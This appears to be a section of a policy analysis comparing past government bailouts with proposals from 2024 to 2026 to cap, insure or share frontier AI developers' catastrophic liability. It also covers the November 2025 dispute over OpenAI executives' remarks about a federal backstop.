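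The Treasury lost more than $10 billion on GM but made a profit on AIG and on the bank programme. Yet of the three rescues, GM's was the one from which lenders learned that they could lose money. Profit is therefore a poor measure of whether a rescue discourages risk.

### The Dodd-Frank limits of 2010

The Dodd-Frank Act would have ruled out the loan to AIG. The Fed may now make emergency loans only through a programme with "broad-based eligibility", and only if the Treasury Secretary approves. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and a programme designed to save one company from bankruptcy does not count as broad. Under a rule the Fed adopted in 2015, at least five companies must be eligible. The rule also requires a penalty rate, which it defines as a rate higher than the market rate in normal times.

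The FDIC's resolution procedure is for a failing financial company whose ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous. The boards of the Fed and the FDIC must usually each recommend it by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president. The FDIC makes creditors bear losses, dismisses the managers responsible for the company's condition, and can recover up to two years of their pay. Shareholders get nothing until creditors have been paid. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep vital operations going, but it must repay the loan from the company's assets or, if those are not enough, from a charge on other large financial companies.

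The procedure covers only companies that earn at least 85% of their revenue from financial business. An AI developer would have to go through ordinary bankruptcy, as GM did.

Supporters of the limits argue that lenders will watch a company's risks more closely if no official can rescue it alone. They also think that an unelected central bank should not choose which companies survive, and that a broad programme at least treats competitors alike. But the Act limits the Fed and cannot bind Congress, which can approve a new rescue at any time. Lenders who expect one may still charge too little interest for the risk.

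Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who led the response in 2008, fear that the limits will make the next panic worse. Congress may act too late or reject a rescue. Lawson and Kulam recount that the House of Representatives rejected the bank bailout on 29 September 2008, and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8%. Congress passed a revised bill four days later, but AIG had needed its money within hours. The resolution procedure is meant to fill this gap for financial companies, though the FDIC has not yet used it on a large one.

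### Airlines, the Federal Reserve and Boeing in 2020

In March 2020, Congress responded to the pandemic with the CARES Act, which provided $25 billion to pay the wages of passenger airlines' staff. Large airlines received roughly 70% of their aid as grants and the rest as ten-year loans, at 1% interest for the first five years. The Treasury took warrants to buy shares worth 10% of the loans. For each $1 billion of aid, it therefore received warrants on about $30 million of shares, compared with $150 million under the bank programme of 2008.

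In return for their 2020 rescue, airlines could not involuntarily lay off staff before the end of September 2020. They could not buy back shares or pay dividends until the end of September 2021, and they had to limit executives' pay. The airlines had not caused the pandemic, but critics pointed out that they had spent tens of billions of dollars on buybacks in the years before it, money they could have kept in reserve.

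The conditions on airline aid worked only while they were in force. On 1 October 2020, the day after the ban on layoffs ended, American and United began laying off about 32,000 people. Congress then approved two more rounds of support, bringing the total for passenger airlines to about $54 billion. The ban on buybacks kept airlines from passing public money straight to shareholders, but it did not require them to hold larger reserves afterwards. United and Southwest announced new buybacks in the autumn of 2024.

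The Fed's lending was much larger and mostly came with fewer conditions. On 23 March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds, with Treasury money to absorb the first losses. The two bond programmes could eventually have bought up to $750 billion of debt, mainly issued by companies with a sound credit rating on the day before the announcement. One would have lent directly to companies at a market rate plus a fee of one percentage point, but no company used it. The other bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds from investors, and it placed no limits on the issuers' buybacks, pay or layoffs.

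A third programme, for medium-sized businesses, charged three percentage points above Libor and did restrict pay, dividends and buybacks. It lent about $17.5 billion of a possible $600 billion. The conditions may have put borrowers off, but banks also had to arrange each loan and keep 5% of the risk, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

Investors started buying corporate bonds again soon after the Fed's announcement, and Boeing was among the companies that benefited. In March it had asked for at least $60 billion of public support for the aerospace industry. Congress set aside $17 billion for companies important to national security, which many people understood to be for Boeing. Its chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company would look at other options if the Treasury wanted shares in return. On 30 April Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors and said it would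 not need government aid.

The prospect of giving up shares probably pushed Boeing towards private money, as a strict condition is supposed to do. But the Fed's promise had helped make that money available, and Boeing could benefit from the promise without accepting any public conditions. Even the direct aid it avoided came with no safety conditions, although regulators had grounded its 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes that killed 346 people.

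### Comparing the conditions

| Rescue | Price | State's claim on shares | Managers | Lenders and trading partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, 2008 | At least 12%, soon cut | 79.9% | Chief executive replaced | Paid in full |
| Banks, 2008 | 5%, then 9% | Warrants worth 15% of the investment | Mostly stayed, with pay limits | Mostly paid in full |
| GM and Chrysler, 2009 | Loans, largely exchanged for shares | About 61% of GM and 10% of Chrysler | Chief executives replaced | Large losses |
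| Airlines, 2020 | Mostly grants, loans at 1% | Warrants worth about 3% of the aid | Stayed, with pay limits | Protected |
| Fed bond purchases, 2020 | Market prices | None | No conditions | Protected |

A high price discourages companies that can borrow elsewhere, which may be why none used the Fed's direct bond programme in 2020. The state finds it much harder to keep charging a high price to a company it has decided to save, as with AIG, whose original interest rate lasted eight weeks.

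Taking shares penalizes the owners without using up the company's cash. But even AIG's owners did better than they would have without a rescue. Morris Offit, one of its directors, testified that they would keep a 20% interest "rather than being wiped out by a bankruptcy". In the financing example at the start, the prospect of losing everything did not deter the owners from the risky plan, so a condition that leaves them a fifth of the company is unlikely to deter them either.

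Pay limits affect the people who choose the risks, and bankers clearly disliked them. However, Congress imposed the limits after the bad loans had been made, so banks' rush to repay the rescue money does not show that executives would have been more careful if they had expected such limits. The form of pay matters too. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) noted a dispute over whether paying executives in shares aligns them with other shareholders or encourages "wild risks". The danger of encouraging such risks is greater when a company is close to failure, because its shares have little value left to lose.

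Dismissal has better support, since Dam and Koetter found that removing managers reduced the extra risk at German banks that expected rescue. It works less well if the person dismissed was not responsible for the trouble. AIG's Robert Willumstad had been chief executive for only three months, whereas Wagoner had run GM since 2000. The Treasury could also appoint two directors at any bank that missed six dividends. *The Carrot and the Stick*, a study of those appointments, points out that banks which dislike such interference will try to avoid it, so the threat of appointments may make them less tempted to run short of capital.

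Of these conditions, only losses for creditors directly make risky borrowing more expensive before a crisis, and only the carmakers' lenders suffered large losses. GM's bondholders could not withdraw their money overnight, and the worst of the panic had passed by June 2009. Officials also had five months between agreeing the first loan and GM's bankruptcy to arrange the finance and the warranties, compared with a weekend for AIG.

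## Proposals since 2024 to cap or insure AI developers' liability

The conditions attached to past rescues applied to companies already in trouble and dealt mainly with financial risk. Since 2024, several proposals have addressed the safety risk of frontier AI by trying to settle in advance who would pay for an accident. They all have to deal with the judgment-proof problem, which is that a developer could cause far more damage than it could pay for. Capping the developer's liability seems likely to make that problem worse, but one of the earliest proposals includes a cap.

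### A cap with compulsory insurance

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules borrowed from nuclear law. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of power grids or biological weapons. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, though it could still argue that victims had failed to limit their own losses. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not the businesses that used its model.

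Trout defends the cap on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the cap is well above the company's assets, victims lose nothing they could have collected. Compulsory insurance then adds money that would not otherwise exist, and insurers can offer it at an affordable price only if their exposure is limited. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful and expects it would only make them do less. He offers no evidence for that figure, and doing less may be the right response to a dangerous activity.

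The insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to insure against debts it would never pay. Trout adds that the developer leading the race probably underestimates the danger most, a version of the winner's curse. Under compulsory insurance, that developer pays a premium now, based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own.

Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers often hold back from such work because their rivals would share the benefit. Trout thinks AI catastrophes would be so large that insurers would have to pool their money, which would remove the competition. His model is the nuclear industry, where the operators run their own inspectorate. When one utility ignored its warnings, the inspectorate took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator,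 which led to the dismissal of the utility's two top executives. A single pool could overcharge, so he suggests regulating premiums or encouraging developers to insure one another.

### Why the premium must depend on care

In the safety example at the start, a company worth $20 billion had a product with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The company skipped a $0.5 billion precaution that would have halved that chance, because it would have reduced the company's own expected loss by only $0.2 billion.

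Now suppose the law caps liability at $60 billion and requires insurance for the whole amount. If the insurer charges the expected cost of claims, the premium is $1.2 billion without the precaution and $0.6 billion with it. The precaution saves the company $0.6 billion in premiums, more than it costs, so the company takes it.

If the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the company takes the precaution, the precaution saves the company nothing. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer pays the whole claim and the company keeps its own $20 billion.

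| Arrangement | What the $0.5 billion precaution saves the company |
|---|---|
| No insurance, assets of $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $60 billion cap, insurance priced by risk | $0.6 billion |
| $60 billion cap, insurance at a flat price | Nothing |

A flat premium can still discourage the activity itself. The product in the example earned a profit of $1 billion, and launching it cost society $1.5 billion even with the precaution. A flat premium of $1.2 billion would stop the launch. Trout relies on this effect in his December 2025 paper. He concedes that insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but they can easily see how large a developer's operations are and charge accordingly.

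The $60 billion cap also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear $40 billion of possible damage. With the precaution, the chance of that damage is 1%, so their expected loss is $0.4 billion. The cap is about three times what Trout later estimated that private insurers could cover for one company.

### State indemnity priced by a survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the state indemnify developers for disasters too large for any insurer to cover and charge them a fee for every large training run. Any developer whose models use more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate its likelihood in regular surveys.

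Nobody can check such estimates against past disasters, because none has happened. The paper therefore uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer ÷ predicted share)

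The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. In its full form, the method also rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because people reasonably treat what they know as a clue to what others know. Suppose experts must say whether a certain disaster is likely. Either 60% of them have seen worrying evidence or only 20% have, and the two cases are equally probable beforehand. An expert who has seen such evidence should think the 60% case three times as probable as the other, and so predict that half the group will answer "likely". An expert who has seen none should predict a third. If everyone else answers honestly, each kind of expert can expect these scores:

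| Expert | Score for answering "likely" | Score for answering "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen worrying evidence | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Has seen none | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The worried expert knows that the group's average prediction includes predictions from people who have seen nothing, and so expects "likely" to be more common than the group predicts.

Developers still have a reason to lie, since a low risk estimate reduces their fees. The paper suggests paying much more for high scores, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees might exaggerate the danger to raise those fees. The paper also suggests ensuring that independent experts far outnumber developers, because people profit from honesty only if they expect most others to be honest too.

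The method also fails if experts base their predictions on a recent poll instead of their own knowledge. The paper proposes barring participants from polling one another just before the survey, but AI researchers often publish their estimates of the risk of disaster. More seriously, the scores reward honesty rather than accuracy, so the payouts will not reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

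The basis for the fee matters as much as the experts' honesty. The paper criticises the old nuclear indemnity for charging a fee that ignored safety, yet it recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for software efficiency. Two developers with the same adjusted computing power would pay the same fee, however carefully each tested its model. The scheme would reward care only if the survey also covered each developer's precautions, which would require experts to know a good deal about what happens inside rival companies.

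The money would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the fund supplies $12 million. Developers could cheat by agreeing to back one another's projects, so this part also depends on policing collusion.

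### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risk through these smaller cases, before a catastrophe left them unable to pay.

In the safety example, suppose that whatever makes the $100 billion accident possible also causes small accidents that do $0.1 billion of damage. The chance of a small accident is 20%, and the precaution halves this chance too. A company worth $20 billion would leave $80 billion of the large accident unpaid, which is an expected cost of $1.6 billion at a 2% chance. A court could recover this by adding $8 billion to the damages for each small accident. The precaution would then save the company $0.81 billion on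 small accidents and $0.2 billion on the large one. The total, $1.01 billion, equals what the precaution saves society.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects to such damages on four grounds. They would have no precedent and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Some catastrophes may come without smaller accidents to warn of them. Courts would have to guess how closely the small accidents were related to the large one. Developers might also find it more worthwhile to spend money on good lawyers than on safety.

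Relying on the jury's guess is a serious weakness. If the jury in the example awarded $2 billion instead of $8 billion, the precaution would save the company only $0.41 billion, so the company would again skip it. But a state agency or an insurer would also have to guess how likely the catastrophe is. Under Weil's method, the jury at least guesses after a real accident, which supplies some evidence about how the system fails.

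### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one developer cannot fully pay for a catastrophe, the others should jointly pay the rest. The scheme is modeled on the state guaranty funds that cover an insolvent insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

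The company in the safety example would still lose only its own $20 billion, so the precaution would still reduce its expected loss by $0.2 billion. Its rivals would owe the other $80 billion, so the precaution would reduce their expected bill by $0.8 billion. With four equal rivals, each would save $0.2 billion, so none would pay for the precaution alone, but together they would come out $0.3 billion ahead even after paying for it.

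Friedman hopes that shared liability would lead developers to inspect one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. In the nuclear industry, shared liability did not lead reactor operators to inspect one another until after the Three Mile Island accident, which gives some reason to doubt this. Trout concludes from this that developers may ignore a payment they would owe only after a disaster, and prefers that they pay premiums in advance.

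To avoid adding moral hazard, Friedman proposes that the other developers pay only once the responsible company has run out of money, which leaves that company's incentives as they are now. He suggests an exception for a company that is close to a major safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might pass to someone less scrupulous. This would turn the scheme into a private bailout, and the German bank rescues suggest that a bailout paid for by rivals can still encourage recklessness.

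Like the flat premium, the formula for shares takes little account of how carefully a developer works, because computing power, model size and revenue mainly measure the scale of its work. The pool could also be weakest when victims need it most, since a catastrophe that destroyed confidence in AI would hurt every contributor at once.

### Trout's change of mind

In 2024 Trout and Weil both treated judgment-proofness, a developer's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the main problem. By December 2025 Trout had concluded that other problems were at least as important, a result he said "came as a surprise". The biggest technology companies passed his $20 billion solvency test, and insurers will cover little more than that, so insurance would hardly change how much those companies stood to lose.

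He now puts more weight on competition for customers, safety research that rivals can copy for free, the reputation all developers share, and overconfident founders. These are good reasons to look beyond solvency, but his test doesn't show that solvency no longer matters, because it uses the size of an insurance policy rather than the size of a possible disaster. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, and Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that could easily pay $20 billion might be unable to pay for either.

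Trout's company figures also date from about July 2025, and they soon became outdated because the industry was growing so quickly. OpenAI's revenue, for example, had just grown eighteenfold in two years. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds and has reportedly considered using investors' money for future ones. Its case shows that a start-up can now survive a bill of more than $1 billion, but not that it could survive one of $20 billion.

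Trout still wants compulsory insurance, but his reasons have changed. He warns against requiring many companies to carry small policies for everyday AI mistakes, because insurers would compete on price and put little effort into prevention. He would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion each in coverage for named catastrophes. The developers could not use insurers they owned, since those insurers would do nothing to check the developers' optimism.

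Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, but probably not much more than $500 million. He would therefore press the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

The price of a $2 billion policy would give a developer little extra reason to take precautions. In the safety example, the policy would raise the company's total stake from $20 billion to $22 billion, and the amount the precaution saves it from $0.2 billion to $0.22 billion. The proposal therefore depends on the mutual's power to inspect developers and refuse cover. Trout supports this with evidence from the nuclear industry, but only from after Three Mile Island. The mutual would also be controlled by the developers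 it is meant to restrain.

### A backlash or a bailout

Compulsory insurance could also reduce charity hazard, because developers would count less on free public help. Trout thinks this hazard arises only when a disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the government considers the industry too important to lose. In 2025 he judged that AI could cause disasters that large, and that politicians of both parties increasingly saw the industry as critical to the economy and national security.

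Private insurers can pay for part of the help that the state would otherwise give free. American nuclear insurers pay for some of the help given to evacuees, so the industry bears that cost through its premiums. An insurer that expects to pay for the emergency response also has a reason to ask how a developer would contain an accident.

Trout adds that people who expect a backlash after an AI disaster should worry less about a bailout, because the two are "mutually exclusive to an extent". If the public blames developers for a disaster, it will want to restrict them, and politicians would find it hard to approve money for them at the same time. After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A developer that expects similar treatment has a strong reason to prevent accidents, even if it could never pay the damages.

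The exclusion is only partial because rescue and punishment can come at different times and reach different people. Congress funded the bank rescue in 2008 but did not pass the Dodd-Frank Act until 2010. A government could also shut down a dangerous model and dismiss the managers while still protecting the developer's lenders, or it could compensate victims and never recover the money. Public anger is therefore more likely to prevent gifts to shareholders than help for everyone else.

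A developer that harmed thousands of people would face far more anger than one that had merely borrowed too much. The prospect of a backlash may therefore discourage developers from taking safety risks more than it discourages them from taking financial ones.

### Layered cover in 2026

CSIS reports that by 2026 more than 60 insurance groups had filed to exclude AI from business policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. Specialist insurers offered AI cover, but only up to $50 million per customer.

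*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing catastrophic AI losses into layers. Ordinary insurers would pay first. The next losses would be covered by a mutual insurer owned by frontier developers and by catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The state would cover losses beyond those layers. The paper's authors include staff of insurance companies and one employee each of OpenAI and Anthropic, though only Trout takes responsibility for every claim.

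By one estimate, private markets could bear losses in the low tens of billions of dollars. Catastrophe bonds would probably cover little of that, because investors must put up all the money in advance and therefore want a high return. Such bonds provide about 0.5% of insurance cover for cyberattacks.

The case for a state layer of insurance rests partly on what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it, then abruptly excluded it. Lenders required the cover, so building projects stopped and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues fear that insurers would likewise stop covering AI after a disaster, turning $100 billion of direct damage into trillions of dollars of lost output.

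A government that commits itself in advance can ask for something in return. This is an advantage over an implicit guarantee, for which the state usually collects nothing. The paper suggests security requirements, more disclosure and premiums. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons. But the paper overstates the nuclear precedent when it describes the government as covering losses above the industry's pool. For large reactors, the Price-Anderson Act now commits Congress only to consider what to do about such losses.

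CSIS also favours a version of Price-Anderson, with roughly $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions and federal money above both. It proposes that Congress prepare the backstop but wait for better data on AI losses before setting its terms. The law would have to specify which failures count as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and which official decides. Such definitions can be disputed for years, as when Merck, a drug company, fought its insurers over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake.

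The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI insurance will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. That argument overlooks moral hazard, because a guarantee can encourage risk-taking even in years without a claim. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes a related plan for licensed AI inspectors, sponsored the CSIS paper.

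### Copying the terrorism insurance programme

Congress created the other main model, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, in 2002. Insurers must offer businesses terrorism coverage and pay the first part of any claims. After a very large attack, the federal government pays most of the rest. It must then recover much of that money through surcharges on commercial insurance, unless total losses are exceptionally high.

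The programme charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout and colleagues call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. The surcharge does little to correct this because policyholders across the market pay it, whether or not their own insurer was careless.

An AI version of terrorism insurance could create a worse incentive, because a developer largely decides how dangerous its own model is. Cheap terrorism insurance can't do much to increase the number of attacks, since the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it.

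Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy a different part of the programme. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs $4–7 million a year to run.

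The same exercise for AI would give insurers, regulators and any future mutual a starting point for setting prices. It would create almost no moral hazard, because the government would ask questions without promising money. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters give useful answers because they regularly make such estimates with their own money at risk. That advantage will shrink if insurers keep excluding AI from their policies, because someone else would then bear the losses they estimate.

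### The dispute over an exemption in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the political debate turned to whether to exempt AI developers from liability altogether. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to support an exemption, arguing that making AI's creators liable guarantees safety. OpenAI said it did not need an exemption. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act brought strict liability into the debate.

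An exemption protects developers much more than most of the proposals above. Trout's cap comes with compulsory insurance, and under an indemnity victims still have someone to pay them. Under an exemption alone, the company in the safety example would save no money by taking the precaution, and its victims could not collect damages from it.

Several states have considered narrower protection for companies that pass an inspection, an approach that Fathom developed. CSIS describes three versions. A Connecticut law lets courts treat a licensed inspector's approval as evidence in a company's favour. A California bill would protect certified systems from some liability. An Ohio bill would presume that an approved company is not liable for the harms the inspector checked for. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct,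 misled the inspector or hid a serious danger.

The Ohio bill would work much like a negligence rule, so the company worth $20 billion would still skip the precaution even if the inspector insisted on it. And if the inspector missed the danger, the victims would usually get nothing, even from a company that could afford to pay them.

Supporters of strict liability argue that the developer knows its model best and can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its makers don't fully understand. A strictly liable developer also pays for harm that occurs despite every reasonable precaution, so it has a reason not to release a model that is too dangerous even when carefully built. Trout adds that a dominant insurer could reduce negligence claims by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence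 by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Under strict liability, the insurer could reduce claims only by preventing harm or disputing its cause.

Opponents worry that strict liability would slow useful innovation, including the adoption of safer technology, and that small developers could not afford the insurance. Strict liability also makes developers pay for accidents that a user could have prevented more easily. And if a company has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause, strict liability gives it a weaker incentive to take precautions than negligence does. Strict liability therefore works best for rich companies, or for poorer ones that must carry insurance priced by risk.

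Bessent was right to connect liability with safety, but liability can't guarantee safety when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. In the same example, a company with $200 billion of assets would take the precaution without insurance, and an exemption would remove its reason to do so. The company worth $20 billion would skip the precaution with or without an exemption. If the accident did $16 trillion of damage, even the richest developer would take only a small part of the harm into account. Three Mile Island also showed that a company with a lot to lose may still not take enough care.

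Refusing an exemption also leaves the state's exposure unchanged. If a developer causes a disaster and cannot pay, the government will face the same pressure to help the victims as it would if the law had protected the company.

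## November 2025: OpenAI's finance chief suggests a federal backstop

The best-known dispute over a backstop for AI began with how OpenAI would pay for its computers, rather than with liability for future accidents. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at the Wall Street Journal's Tech Live conference in California. She thought investors worried too much about a bubble and did not see "enough exuberance about AI", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025).

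OpenAI's commitments gave investors reason to worry. In a post quoted by ITPro, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of just over $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue.

### Friar's remark and her retraction

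Friar said OpenAI wanted the latest chips before its competitors, according to Tom's Hardware. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that she also cited the uncertain lifespan of AI data centres as a reason for government help.

*OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government "backstop" or "guarantee"* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, transcribes the exchange. Friar said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments. When the interviewer asked if she meant a subsidy, she described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said it would make borrowing cheaper and raise the loan-to-value, the share of an asset's value that lenders will advance. The interviewer checked that she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and Friar replied, "Exactly."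 She was endorsing a guarantee, but she also said that nothing of the kind was under way.

Late that night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. She said she had meant that government and the private sector must both help to build industrial capacity. The transcript only partly supports this explanation. Friar talked about competition with China, but she also accurately described what a loan guarantee does for a borrower.

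### Altman's "insurer of last resort"

A podcast interview with Altman came out the same day and seemed to make matters worse. Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?* treats the two appearances as simultaneous, but Altman recorded his interview on 17 October.

In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies the way it insures nuclear reactors, since people will be nervous about AI even if it is fairly safe. (Private insurers and an industry pool have long since replaced the government as insurers of large American reactors.) Altman answered that when something gets big enough, the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", whether or not it is one on paper, "as we've seen in various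 financial crises". He thought the same would happen with AI, given how large he expected its economic impact to be, but he did not want the government to write AI companies' insurance policies.

In his post of 6 November, Altman said he had meant catastrophes, such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country, rather than a company's failure, according to CIOL (2025). His original remarks to Cowen are ambiguous. Cowen's question was about accidents, which favours Altman's explanation. But Altman's examples were financial crises and badly run insurance companies, and he mentioned no AI-caused disaster. He also told Cowen that he meant the phrase differently, without saying how. He was probably talking loosely about any loss too large for private companies to bear.

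On either reading, he was predicting government help rather than asking for it. But he was describing an implicit guarantee as close to inevitable, and he headed the company most likely to benefit from one.

### What Altman ruled out and what he still wanted

In his post of 6 November, Altman was much firmer about ordinary business failure. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote, adding that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions and that others would continue to serve customers if OpenAI failed. He defended the spending by arguing that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger for the company than having too much.

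Altman still favoured two kinds of public support. Governments could build and own computing capacity for their own purposes, and raise cheap capital for it, as long as the public kept the gains. The state could also guarantee loans for chip factories in the United States, the one area in which he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees. Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025) adds that the company had not formally applied for any financing.

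That account is hard to reconcile with *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), a policy paper OpenAI had published two months earlier. In it, the company supported expanding federal loan guarantees "to allow AI companies to confidently purchase US-made chips at scale", citing "reducing financing costs for AI companies procuring high-cost chips" as one of the benefits. This is nearly Friar's proposal, with the added condition that the chips be made in the US.

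Such guarantees would protect the AI companies' lenders, although Altman could reply that they support the factories by assuring them of customers. The September paper is strong evidence that Friar had described a position OpenAI already held, even if she put it more bluntly than her colleagues liked.

Altman's denial was also narrow because it covered only "OpenAI datacenters". He had told Cowen that OpenAI does not operate its own data centres and leaves that to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. A federal guarantee of a supplier's loans would not formally be a guarantee for OpenAI, but it would protect the supplier's lenders if OpenAI could not pay its rent.

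### The letter of 27 October

Reporters soon found that OpenAI had written to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. In the letter, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote mostly about electricity and asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. Lehane also made several requests for financial help.

Lehane's largest request was to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress had created for chip factories, to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid. The credit is worth 35% of eligible investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025), or $35 billion for every $100 billion invested.

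Lehane also asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of goods such as transformers, copper and electrical steel. OpenAI would have benefited indirectly, from faster delivery and perhaps lower prices. OpenAI used broader language in other letters. In March it had asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure. In May OpenAI (2025) repeated the phrase to the Energy Department, describing such help as "credit enhancement", a term for anything that makes a loan safer for the lender. It also proposed "government offtake and guarantees". Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces.

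When the October letter attracted attention, Altman replied that its proposals were for the whole AI sector, not OpenAI in particular (The Decoder, 2025). His description matches the letter's wording, but it doesn't change who bears the risk, and OpenAI, with $1.4 trillion of commitments, would gain more than most companies from help for the whole sector.

One request in the October letter concerned safety risk. Lehane proposed "liability protections" for companies that work voluntarily with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. He gave the example of a federal law overriding state rules on the safety of frontier models. He did not say whether the law should also block claims for damages, though he complained about "state-based liability regimes". If it did, developers that agreed to cooperate with the center would have less to lose from an accident, without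 having to commit to any particular precaution.

### How each kind of support shifts risk

In the financing example at the start, the owners put up 20 and lenders put up 80. The safe plan paid 110, and the risky plan paid either 160 or 40, with equal odds. A guarantee favoured the risky plan by making credit cheaper, and cheaper credit is the first of the two benefits Friar mentioned.

Her second benefit, a higher loan-to-value ratio, strengthens the incentive. Suppose the guarantee lets the owners borrow 90 and put in 10. Under the safe plan they keep 20. Under the risky plan they keep 70 half the time, an average of 35. The other half of the time, the state pays the lenders 50. The state's expected cost rises from 20 to 25.

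Suppose instead that the state contributes 35 through a 35% tax credit, so the owners put in 20 and need to borrow only 45. If the owners choose the risky plan, the lenders must receive 50 in the good outcome to make up for getting 40 in the bad one.

| Support | Owners expect, safe plan | Owners expect, risky plan | Gain from choosing the risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, loan of 80 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
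| Guarantee, loan of 80 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Guarantee, loan of 90 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Tax credit of 35, loan of 45 | 65 | 55 | −10 |

The credit costs the state more than either guarantee, but it gives the owners no reason to gamble, because the state pays the same amount whichever plan they choose and the lenders still bear the losses. It does, however, encourage them to build too much. A data centre that costs 100 and is certain to earn only 80 wastes 20, but a credit of 35 would leave its owners 15 ahead.

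Guaranteeing a chip factory's loans tempts the factory's owners to take risks, just as guaranteeing an AI developer's loans tempts the developer. The owners might build for demand that never arrives. The developer gets a larger and perhaps cheaper supply of chips, but its own lenders could still lose money if it fails.

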